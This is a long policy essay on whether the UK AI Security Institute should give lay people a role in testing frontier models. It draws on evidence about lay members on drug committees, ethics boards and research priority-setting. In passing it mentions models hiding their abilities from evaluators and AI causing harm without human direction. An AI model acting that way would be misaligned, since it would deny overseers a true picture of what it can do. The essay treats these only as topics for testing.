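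Commercial confidentiality is a separate problem, because a company's secrets can be valuable without being dangerous. Someone who knew an unreleased model's test results could trade on them or warn a competitor. But lay members can sign the same non-disclosure agreements as staff and follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Standing members could also learn in training what they may repeat and to whom.

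A confidentiality agreement solves the problem of leaks but could stop a lay member from raising concerns. The Commons committee heard that contractual restrictions can discourage AI companies' staff from doing so. A member who thought AISI had understated a result could complain only to the people who wrote it. The agreement would need an exception, such as a right to take a concern in confidence to the chair of a named parliamentary committee. Companies would also have to let the lay member see their secrets, and they can refuse while access is voluntary.

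The third obstacle is the timetable, because AISI's write-up of the Mythos evaluation had to be ready within days of the announcement. An HFEA member, who works three days a month, might not have been working that week. AISI's account gives no start date, and AISI often has models before release, so the testing itself may have begun before 7 April.

Standing members could be trained, which would help them follow a draft quickly because they would already know what a cyber range is and what AISI said about the last model. Training would not make them available at short notice, so AISI would need either a rota or a member paid to be on call. Their time would be better spent on the test designs and rules on wording that staff prepare between evaluations.

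Lay members could also review an evaluation afterwards. This suits a body that only reports, because nobody is waiting for its permission and it can correct an earlier judgement, as AISI has had to do. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber capabilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend. A review panel could ask how AISI had presented the earlier estimate and whether readers had thought it more certain than it was.

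Such a review would have to be quick. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in early June, about nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, so a panel that took six months would be commenting on a model that Anthropic had already replaced. A review also could not help anyone who had relied on a misleading summary in the meantime. It is a reasonable substitute for having a lay member present during the evaluation when the purpose is to improve the next one, but a poor substitute when a warning is urgent.

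### Losing access altogether

The hardest obstacle is that AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and the events of 2026 show how little control it has over that. The American export restrictions, which Anthropic announced on 12 June, barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. To comply, the company cut off all its customers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* reported. The restrictions were temporary, but in July Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that Britain's access to critical technologies could be cut off "at the whim" of its partners.

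On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every developer's models. De Zoete made the same point in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

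On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an American official called it the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic gave AISI no reason for the decision on Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, so it is not clear whether the request explains it.

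The White House reversed its position after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping to bring ministers and technology executives together. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

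Clearance and training would not remove this obstacle, and neither would a statutory board. A lay seat might make access slightly harder to get, because a company's lawyers or an American official would have one more person to object to, though there is no direct evidence of this. AISI could reduce the risk by keeping lay members away from developers' confidential material, but that would limit them mainly to test design and the wording of what it publishes.

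A legal right of access would be a stronger answer. The Commons committee listed the lack of one among the main weaknesses in British safeguards. With such a right, companies could no longer make their cooperation conditional on excluding lay members. But it would not have settled the June dispute, because a company facing an American export order and a British demand for the same model would probably obey the American order and might withdraw the model from Britain.

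AISI can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because the files needed to run them are public. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A lay member could follow this kind of evaluation from test design to published wording without signing a developer's non-disclosure agreement. The models tested would be some months behind the most capable systems, but a minister could try out a lay seat this way without asking Anthropic or the White House.

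## What lay members change on expert committees

A lay member who read AISI's drafts or questioned its choice of networks to simulate would be one non-specialist among engineers. Medical committees that review research, advise on drugs and award grants have included lay members alongside specialists for decades. Researchers have tried to measure the difference these members make, and their findings depend heavily on what they counted.

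Lay members' effect on votes is the easiest to measure, by checking whether they vote differently from experts and whether their votes change the result. Lay members may also ask questions that nobody else would have asked, or get the committee to reword a document. On research ethics committees, this is usually the consent form, which tells potential volunteers what a study involves. Rewording improves the form only if volunteers understand it better, which is harder to measure.

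### Votes on US drug committees

The largest count of lay votes comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. When a drug raises difficult questions, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The FDA makes the final decision and does not have to follow the committee's advice. Most drug committees also have a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public, and a patient representative, who knows the condition from personal experience, family or advocacy work. Patient representatives are not strictly lay, because someone waiting for a new drug has a stake in the vote. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* notes that some committees have no patient representative and that those who serve cannot always vote.

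The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) covers 5,719 individual votes at 316 meetings between 1997 and 2012. Consumer representatives, who cast about 7% of the votes, were 22% less likely than experts to vote for approval. Patient representatives, who cast about 4%, were 34% more likely. The institute, part of George Mason University, mainly examined whether members with financial ties to drug companies voted differently. Lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline sat on its advisory board.

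Those percentages sound larger than they are because they come from a logistic regression, a statistical model that works in odds, and so appear to describe changes in odds rather than in the share of votes. The raw figures fit that reading. Among members without financial ties, experts voted for approval 62.6% of the time, consumer representatives 55.9% and patient representatives 68.2%, so each lay group differed from the experts by about six points. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap with roughly 400 consumer votes, but it is a more plausible explanation for the gap in the 230 or so patient votes.

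The gaps also run in opposite directions, so someone who pooled the votes of all the non-experts would find a difference of only about two points and might conclude that lay members vote like everyone else.

Zuckerman (2006), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, did reach roughly that conclusion. She analysed 866 votes on 89 products between 1998 and 2005, from a random sample of six drug committees and five medical device panels. On the drug committees, consumer representatives voted for approval 75% of the time, physicians and scientists each 73%, and physicians who were also scientists 80%. But the consumer figure rests on 36 votes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 86%. That is too wide to rule out a six-point gap, so her result does not contradict the later, larger study. Only three patients voted in her sample, all for approval.

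Few recent studies compare the votes of lay members with those of experts. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, does not separate lay members' votes from the rest.

Financial ties may affect lay members more than experts. In the Searle data, patient representatives with a tie to a drug company voted for approval 85.7% of the time, against 68.2% for those without one. For consumer representatives the figures were 69.0% and 55.9%. Both differences fall just short of statistical significance, but the gap among experts was less than two points. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked for less direct ties at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one patient or consumer representative was active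 in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the donors included the company whose drug was under review.

Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes. Still, an AI institute that recruited its lay members through charities and campaign groups would need to ask who funds those groups, including whether AI developers do.

### Why few changed votes do not mean no influence

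The Searle researchers recounted the committees' results without the members who had financial ties, but not without the lay members. Nearly all the members with ties were experts, and until 2008 they held about 23% of the seats on average. Removing all their votes would have changed five recommendations in sixteen years, four of which involved a tied vote. This is probably because a few votes seldom change the result when the majority is large, whoever casts them, and not because these members had almost no influence. One consumer representative's vote could hardly change more results.

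Because committees discuss a drug before voting on it, comparing final votes cannot show whether a lay member persuaded the experts or deferred to them. Suppose a consumer representative convinces the whole committee that a side effect is worse than it looked, and everyone votes against the drug. The lay member's vote then matches the experts' votes, as it would if the lay member had formed no view and simply followed them.

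Grant panels partly avoid this problem, because some of them score applications both before and after they meet. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American funder of medical research, did so in its first round in 2012, which Rachael Fleurence and colleagues described two years later. Scientists working alone first scored 480 applications. A new panel of 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 other stakeholders then scored applications, discussed them in person and scored them again. The patients and stakeholders agreed little with the leading scientific reviewers before the discussion, but the panel agreed much more closely afterwards. Only 13 of the final top 25 applications had been in the scientists' initial top 25.

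That is a large change, but patients and stakeholders may not have caused all of it. A new group of scientists would also have reordered the list, and convergence alone does not show who moved towards whom. The round does show that lay reviewers arrived with their own views, which the final scores would not have shown.

The US Department of Defense has included breast cancer survivors and advocates as voting members of its breast cancer research panels since 1995. Andejeski and colleagues (2002) compared panel scores with and without those members' votes and found little difference overall. But the members voted after the discussion, so the comparison, like the FDA figures, can't show whether the survivors and advocates influenced how other members voted.

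A yes or no vote also leaves out most of what a committee says. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* addresses this concern by examining how members of the FDA's cancer drug committee explained their votes between 2008 and 2022. Zuckerman found that many members severely criticised a product's studies and then voted for approval. Committees often attached conditions to their approval, as many as 14 for one device. A lay member could get a warning onto a label without changing any votes, although Zuckerman also found that the FDA often did not impose the conditions its committees recommended.

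The FDA, quoted by Kanter and Mankowitz, says a member's main impact is what they contribute to the discussion. This is probably right, though it is also a convenient view for an agency that does not have to follow the votes. It does not prove that lay members have influence that the votes don't show, because the difference in votes would also be small if they had no influence. Researchers have to study the discussions to find out.

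### Speaking and reviewing on ethics boards

In the United States, institutional review boards must approve most medical research on people before it starts. Federal rules require each board to have at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one who has no other connection with the institution. One person can fill both roles, and boards usually call such people community members.

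A board usually assigns each application to a primary reviewer, and sometimes to a second or third, who study it closely and lead the discussion. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) reports on meetings at eight of the 25 American medical centres with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. Chairs and primary reviewers contributed substantially, and the other members said little. Most experts on a board are therefore quiet most of the time, so a quiet lay member is less remarkable.

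For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) observed and recorded 17 meetings that community members attended, and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Community members were seldom primary reviewers and were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in the same positions. But when they weren't assigned to review an application, they played a markedly greater role in the discussion than other unassigned members, and they concentrated on what the consent form disclosed. As reviewers, they tended to raise confidentiality. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a non-scientist's view of the research more than they represented a community.

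Community members contributed less than the scientists in formal reviews but more in unprompted remarks by members who were not giving those reviews, so they can look passive or active depending on which is counted. The work covers a small number of meetings at large medical centres, and it measures what community members talked about, not what they changed.

There is some evidence that lay members change consent forms. Klitzman (2012), in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, interviewed 46 people, mostly chairs and administrators, from 34 American institutions. Some boards asked community members to review whole applications, and others asked them to review only the consent form. One chair said his board gave community members' opinions extra weight and would postpone an application if the consent form was unclear. Postponement gives the researcher a strong reason to rewrite the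 form. But this is one chair's description of his own board, and Klitzman did not observe meetings or compare drafts.

Lay members can review consent forms well without being skilled at argument, because their own confusion is evidence that a form is unclear. A lay member has no standing to dispute a physician's judgment that a dose is safe, but if the lay member can't follow a sentence the physician calls clear, that sentence is unclear to at least one of the people it is for, and the physician's greater knowledge doesn't change that.

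However, lay members can end up reviewing only the consent form. *A blank check or a global public good*, a study of ethics committees in Colombia during the pandemic, includes interviews with community members who read only the form and stayed out of discussion of the research itself. A clear form does little to protect volunteers if the study is badly designed or needlessly risky.

These interviews and recordings cannot show whether forms became clearer to volunteers. To find out, someone would have to test volunteers on the forms as they stood before and after a lay member's comments. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found 38 empirical studies worldwide, of which 19 were surveys and 13 relied on interviews, and concluded that there are few studies of how membership affects decisions. We can therefore learn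 much more from the literature on ethics boards about how lay members feel than about what they achieve.

### Drug appraisal and food safety in the UK

NICE, which advises on the treatments that England's National Health Service should fund, includes lay members on its appraisal committees. For each treatment, a small lead team prepares the discussion, and the lay member on that team presents the evidence from patients. Patients with the condition may also attend and answer questions, but they do not vote. A NICE lay member therefore has a set task and a guaranteed turn to speak, which many community members on American boards lack.

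NICE's committees normally decide by consensus, so nobody can repeat the FDA comparison there. Their published reasons don't usually identify which member raised a point, so an outsider can see that a committee considered what patients said but generally can't tell whether the lay member prompted it.

Food safety is closer to AI testing, since several committees that advise the UK's Food Standards Agency assess hazards but don't license anything. The Committee on Toxicity, which advises on how harmful chemicals in food may be, has lay members alongside its toxicologists. Lay seats like these spread after the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis of the 1990s damaged trust in official scientific advice. Research published in 2010 by Kevin Jones and Alan Irwin described uncertainty about what the lay role on such committees was for. A toxicology committee has no consent forms to review or licences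 to vote on, so it has no obvious task for its lay members. AISI may face the same problem, because its work is more like a toxicology committee's than an ethics board's.

### How deference arises

Lay people sometimes disagree with experts when asked separately. In one study cited in Tumilty and colleagues' review, healthy people rated typical medical research as riskier than it would be classified under federal regulations. If lay members rely on the scientists on their committee, as the review also found, the committee loses the different judgement it appointed them to provide.

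Technical language is the most obvious cause. *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members* (Sengupta and Lo, 2003) surveyed 32 such members of 11 boards at leading American medical institutions. Klitzman reports that 88% had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, and 78% wanted more education. One of Klitzman's interviewees, a longtime administrator who was neither a scientist nor a physician, admitted that "sometimes I think my questions are stupid", though nobody had told her so.

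Experts also defer when the subject moves outside their own field. Zuckerman recounts that at a 1998 FDA meeting on an arthritis drug, a physician on the committee called himself "ignorant of most statistical issues" and said the data could therefore impress him very much. Experts face this difficulty on some agenda items and lay members on nearly all of them. On an AISI advisory board, a specialist in biological weapons might depend as much as a lay member on what the engineers said about a simulated network.

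Lay members find it harder to disagree with experts when they are alone. American rules allow an ethics board to have only one lay member, and FDA drug committees usually have one consumer and one patient representative among about a dozen experts. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When one other person broke with the group, agreement with the wrong answer fell to about a quarter of its previous level. Asch's participants were strangers judging something they could all see. A lay member who disagrees with a statistician has more reason to suspect that the majority is right, and so may need an ally even more.

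The order in which members speak also matters. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers meetings of an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005 at which members disagreed. Members whose seats made them speak later were significantly more likely to end up in the minority, which would be unlikely if they simply copied earlier speakers. One explanation is that early speakers win over undecided members before a late speaker with a different view can reach them. Consumer representatives do not vote on device panels, so this is evidence about speaking order in general. It suggests that lay members have a harder time persuading others when the chair calls on them last, even if they never give in.

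Chairs have more influence than most members over what lay members change. Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect* quotes Sengupta as saying that a board's culture will change only if scientists, including the chair, respond differently to lay members. She suspected chairs would not be pleased to hear this because they already thought they had too much to do.

Selection can remove much of the difference between lay and expert members before the first meeting. In Sengupta and Lo's sample, 71.9% of the members held advanced degrees. Institutions in Klitzman's interviews often found community members by word of mouth, and those members included a medical malpractice lawyer and a retired director of research. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining an ethics board in Louisiana as a community member after more than 50 years as a research scientist,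 during 25 of which he served on such boards. Before joining, he had talked to his own doctor, who was then head of the board.

A lay member who resembles the experts probably defers less on technical points than a shopkeeper would, and may catch more errors, but is also less likely to notice what a shopkeeper would find strange or unfair. Choosing such people may therefore reduce deference but also weaken the reason for having a lay seat. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* reports a similar complaint from public interest groups, who told the FDA that many consumer seats were vacant or held by people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups.

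Long service may have the same effect more slowly. The lay members Sengupta and Lo studied had served for 8.4 years on average, long enough to pick up the scientists' vocabulary and their sense of which risks are normal. Klitzman doubts that this figure is typical, since people who felt overwhelmed may have left early and so missed the survey. Long-serving members may instead grow bolder. None of these studies followed the same lay members from their first year to their eighth, so although it is reasonable to suspect that members drift towards the expert view, there is little direct evidence that they do.

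A vague job description contributes to all of this. Tumilty and colleagues describe research that compared non-scientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers on behalf of a particular community. The non-scientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisory board members saw themselves as experts on their own community. In a British study from the same review, some ethics committee members could not clearly say whether they were expert or lay.

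### What makes influence larger, and what AISI could copy

The evidence is strongest that lay members have influence when a committee faces a question they can answer better than experts can. Whether a consent form is clear is one such question. AISI's closest equivalent is whether the published summary of an evaluation is clear, since a lay reader's misunderstanding is evidence of a problem in the draft. AISI could meet this condition now. The condition is harder to meet when AISI chooses which networks to simulate, because a lay member's view is only one opinion among several and the engineers can answer it with arguments about cost. A lay member would depend more on the other conditions in that case.

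Lay members have more influence when they have a task to prepare and a fixed turn to speak. On ethics boards, the members who present applications shape the discussion, and NICE gives its lay members a comparable job. AISI could ask a lay adviser to write half a page on each draft test plan and discuss it before hearing from the engineers. This would cost almost nothing. It could also go wrong, since community members in the recordings by Lidz and colleagues were uneasy as reviewers. But they had the same job as the scientists, and a lay adviser at AISI should have a different one.

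There is little research on how many lay members a committee should have, and the case for more than one rests mostly on experiments like Asch's on conformity. A lay majority like the HFEA's isn't feasible for a technical advisory board and would look odd there. Two or three lay members are feasible, and one who didn't understand a slide could at least check whether the others had.

Training is popular with lay members and easy to provide, though its effect on their influence is unmeasured. Most of the community members in Klitzman's interviews received little or no orientation. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that the 28 non-scientists on the National Institutes of Health's own 14 boards said they contributed actively and that others listened. Members at academic medical centres, by contrast, felt ill prepared and not respected.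 Training might explain the difference, but so might better chairs or different kinds of recruits.

The FDA trains its patient representatives in how it regulates drugs and covers their travel and lost salary. Lenhart (2026), in *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program*, wants US agencies to copy this for AI systems that help make decisions on matters like housing, jobs and bail. She would add training to help representatives resist intimidation by academics and industry. She also reports that the FDA's patient representatives have not known what effect they have on decisions. AISI could avoid that by telling lay members in writing what it did with each comment. It could also appoint them for a single term of three or four years to limit any drift towards the staff's view.

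Lenhart's proposal also raises a difficulty for AISI. She argues that people affected by a system contribute best when discussing a particular use, such as software that screens job applicants, and that general standards for testing AI are less suitable. Most of AISI's work is general in that sense, because it measures what a frontier model can do before anyone knows how people will use it. A lay member would find it easier to comment on a test that simulated an attack on a doctors' surgery than on a score averaged over hundreds of hacking exercises.

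AISI should also have a duty to record disagreement. FDA transcripts record who said what and how each person voted, which allowed researchers to count lay votes. That openness does not guarantee independence, since two-thirds of the recommendations for approval on the drug committees in Zuckerman's sample were unanimous. But an objection is harder to ignore when others can read it. AISI could publish lay members' written dissents about its summaries and test priorities, with the director's reply. Dissents about secret results would have to go to Parliament in confidence.

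AISI cannot give lay members a binding vote. This matters less if lay members influence committees mainly through discussion. But experts may listen to lay members partly because their votes count, in which case a member without a vote would have less influence in the discussion too. The FDA's committees could be used to test this, since consumer representatives vote on drug committees but can speak and not vote on device panels. Someone could compare transcripts from the two and count how often experts take up what the consumer representative says.

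AISI could run its own test more cheaply. It could keep each draft from before a lay member read it, along with the comments and the published version. An outside researcher could then count the changes, give both versions to small business owners, and see which one they understood better.

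## Choosing what to test: lessons from public involvement in research priorities

A lone lay member would have little influence over what AISI tests, so the institute might do better to ask many more people. Some medical research charities already do this when they decide which studies to fund. Over the past two decades they have asked hundreds of patients, carers and clinicians what they want to know, then published a ranked list of their questions.

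### Why the choice is partly about values

AISI has limited staff, computing power and time with each new model, so every test it runs takes the place of another. Suppose it has room for one new set of tests next year, and must choose between measuring how well models help a fraudster imitate a relative's voice on the phone and how well they help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. The fraud would probably hurt thousands of people, most of whom would recover, while the virus would probably hurt nobody but could kill a great many.

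Specialists can narrow this choice. A biologist can estimate how far a model's advice would get a beginner, and an engineer can say whether a test would give a reliable answer within the year. But neither can work out how many defrauded pensioners should count for as much as a small chance of an epidemic. People can disagree about that without being wrong about AI. Some would multiply the probability by the harm and pick the larger figure, while others would give extra weight to catastrophes, or to harms that fall on people who are already badly off.

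### The change of name in February 2025

British ministers made this kind of choice in public. When Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he promised it would look at every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme (McKeon, 2025, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*). On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. His department said the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

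Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah's Commons committee. He argued that the new name better suited an institute that worked on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the country could not benefit from AI without dealing with such risks. He added that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, and that the change met "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute".

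He also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. The institute's agenda still included the risk that AI systems might cause harm without human direction.

Kyle said the work "won't change", and his written statement to Parliament described the priorities as ones the team had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that its focus had been on security from the start. These claims are hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise, or with the institute's founding paper, which listed bias among its early concerns. Perhaps the staff had never done much work on bias, in which case Kyle was bringing the remit into line with practice. Even so, he ruled out future work on it. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered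 with new Challenge Fund* announced the institute's first grant fund under its new name, with up to £200,000 a project for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping control of highly capable systems.

Kyle's claim that other programmes dealt with bias is the weakest of his reasons. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Neither, as he described them, involves testing frontier models. A better argument would have been that university researchers can check a released model for bias without security clearance, whereas few people outside the institute can test whether it helps someone make a weapon. The institute could therefore reasonably spend its time on tests that few others can do.

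The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, objected for different reasons, and its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), did not mention bias. She read AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, where attackers could exploit the models' weaknesses or extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate these risks, but warned that superficial scrutiny in the name of security could lead to AI systems being declared safe before they were ready. She also wanted evaluation to be independent of partnerships with industry.

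Her last point had some force, since Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day. The worry about a clean bill of health is weaker, because AISI does not certify models as safe, though a government that wanted to buy a model might treat a favourable report as a certificate. Her criticisms concern how well and how independently the institute tests. A public list of priorities would not improve either, and could only help the institute choose what to test.

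### What people said they were worried about

Kyle cited no survey or consultation for his claim about public expectations. Sixteen months earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute had reviewed 30 studies of public attitudes, mostly British, in *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023). Fourteen were representative surveys, and the rest were deliberative exercises, interviews, focus groups and one study by peer researchers. The review reported consistent worries about AI making life-changing decisions, such as who gets a job or a welfare benefit. People also worried about privacy, unemployment and discrimination. They wanted independent regulation, and they trusted private companies less than others to develop or regulate the technology.

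How worried people were depended heavily on what the AI was used for. In one national survey, nine in ten people thought AI that detects the risk of cancer was beneficial, while 55% were concerned about virtual healthcare assistants. According to the review, policymakers' focus on issues such as national security might not match the public's main concerns.

This does not show that Kyle was wrong. He was writing about what people expect of one institute, and someone who worries about unfair benefit decisions may be happy for a different body to deal with them. The surveys covered uses of AI, so they show what people worry about rather than what they would want tested. Few people would volunteer an opinion on whether models can hide their abilities from an evaluator, but they might not rank it last after hearing it explained. The Ada Lovelace Institute, whose review recommends public participation,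 also campaigns for it. The findings date from October 2023, when no model could complete the expert hacking tasks that Mythos Preview mostly passed in April 2026. They are poor evidence of what people want tested now, and someone would have to ask people directly to find out.

### How the James Lind Alliance builds a top ten

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative set up in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in partnerships to agree on the unanswered questions that most need research. Each partnership covers one area of health. By 2024 more than 150 partnerships had published their priorities, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*. In its guidebook, the James Lind Alliance (2021) reasons that drug companies and universities do essential work but do not necessarily share the priorities of patients and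 clinicians.

*Research priorities for children's cancer* (Aldiss, Hollis and colleagues, 2023) describes a partnership that shows how the method works. It began with a *steering group*, which sets the scope, approves the surveys and is responsible for completing the project. This one had five parents, one adult survivor, at least 16 professionals and three people from charities. The Alliance's summary of the process calls for equal representation of patients, carers and clinicians, so patients and families had a smaller share of the seats than it recommends. A neutral adviser from the Alliance chaired the meetings.

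The next step was an open *survey*, in which 488 people submitted 1,299 questions about any aspect of childhood cancer between September 2020 and January 2021. Most respondents were parents, and 30% were professionals. The team removed 139 out-of-scope entries, such as "Why does paediatric cancer research receive so very little funding?", which research cannot answer. It merged the rest into 108 clearly worded questions, and the steering group checked that the wording kept the original meaning.

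The *evidence check* then removed questions that research had already answered. The team searched for reviews published since 2017 and asked experts about studies in progress. Four questions had been answered and three were under study, which left 101. Experts have the most influence at this stage, but they can remove a question only if research has answered it or is about to.

For the interim ranking, 327 people each chose up to 15 of the 101 questions. Parents, relatives and friends made up 64% of them and would have dominated a simple count, so the team counted the choices of patients and survivors, families, and professionals separately. It took the top ten from each of the three groups, which came to 21 questions rather than 30 because many of the choices overlapped.

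Children took part separately. In surveys written for different ages, 71 patients and siblings submitted 252 questions and topics, few phrased as questions. Eight children aged 8 to 16 then met, sorted cards into piles and voted with stickers for a top five. Three of their choices closely matched questions already on the adults' shortlist, and adding the other two brought it to 23.

At the final workshop in November 2022, 25 young adults, parents, relatives and professionals ranked the 23 questions in three mixed groups. The facilitators combined the rankings, reshuffled the groups and had them rank again, and then everyone debated the final order together. Effective and kinder treatments came first in the published top ten. The children's first choice came sixth. It was making hospital a better place to be, with better food, internet access, toys and open visiting.

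The method reaches far more people than a committee can, but unevenly. Men and people from ethnic minorities were under-represented in the cancer survey. In a similar exercise on palliative care, 80% of the people who answered the first survey were women and 89% were white (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026, *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care*). People who answer open surveys tend to be those who already follow the charities that advertise them.

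### Whether asking produces a different list

Asking patients and clinicians for their research priorities is useful only if they want different research from what scientists are already doing. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues compared these priorities with existing research in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (2015). They counted the treatments named in the priorities of the first 14 partnerships and in random samples of trials registered between 2003 and 2012 that recruited in the UK.

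| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological medicines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 30% or 31% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, social care, diet and others | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The last column is unsurprising, since drug companies test drugs. The gap between the first two columns matters more, because public bodies and charities also paid for many more drug studies than you would expect from the partnerships' lists. Part of the gap may exist because drug trials are easier to design than trials of talking therapies. Crowe and colleagues suggest it also exists because some questions never occur to researchers. For example, the asthma partnership raised breathing exercises, which surprised a leading respiratory specialist,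 and a funder later paid for a trial.

Most of the trials in this comparison began too early for the lists to have influenced them, so the figures show a difference in priorities, not that researchers ignored the lists. Katherine Cowan co-wrote both the paper and the Alliance's guidebook, but other researchers found something similar for kidney disease. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* reports that about 20% of the clinical research it covers addressed the top ten priorities of patients on or nearing dialysis and their caregivers, and that four of the ten received almost no attention.

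Unlike the evidence above, a small trial in Quebec shows that patients can change what professionals choose. *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2014) describes the trial, in which health centres in six communities had to choose priorities for improving chronic disease care from a list of 37 indicators. In each community, about 14 patients spent a day discussing their care and then voted. In three communities chosen at random, five or six of those patients then met with the professionals for two days to choose priorities together. In the other three, the professionals met alone for two days, without seeing the patients' votes.

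Groups that included patients gave more weight to access to a family doctor, support for self-care and a say in treatment, while groups of professionals alone preferred to reduce emergency visits and improve the technical care of single diseases. Patients ranked a timely appointment second among all 37 indicators, but none of the professionals who met without them chose it.

Boivin and colleagues measured agreement between patients' and professionals' rankings with a correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. It rose from 0.27 to 0.69 where patients took part, and from 0.18 to 0.19 where they did not. They report the difference as a 41% increase in agreement, but it is a gap of 0.41 on the correlation scale. The comparison group addresses a doubt about studies of grant panels, because the professionals who met alone did not move towards the patients' view.

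Patients' priorities also shifted, with less support for respect and empathy, which few professionals had chosen. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether patients had learned something or merely deferred. Involving them cost $9,427 per community, adding 17% to the cost of setting priorities, and the meetings took 10% longer to reach agreement. The trial had only six communities, all in one rural region, and it did not examine whether care improved afterwards. Patients also chose from a list of indicators that experts had mostly written, although the researchers added two after patients and professionals commented on a draft.

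### What happened to the lists

A ranked list of research priorities is useful only if someone acts on it. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships. Researchers said they used a partnership's top ten to strengthen the case for studies they already planned. Nobody reported changing a research plan to take up a priority, or dropping a topic because it was missing from a list. Seven years after a partnership on Lyme disease, no UK research had addressed its priorities.

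Several interviewees said that by the time the list was ready, their steering groups were exhausted and the money had run out. One research funder invited proposals on a listed question, but it consulted nobody from the partnership and worded the invitation so badly that no one could write a proposal for it. Lists did better when a strong charity owned them. Some charities built the priorities into their own strategies and reported progress to their trustees.

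The children's cancer partnership has had the most thorough check of whether funded research matches its priorities. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, matched 452 studies, worth almost £113 million, to the 23 shortlisted questions. The first priority, kinder and more effective treatments, was an aim of 365 studies worth £94 million in total. Five of the 23 questions had no funding, including the children's first choice, a better experience of hospital.

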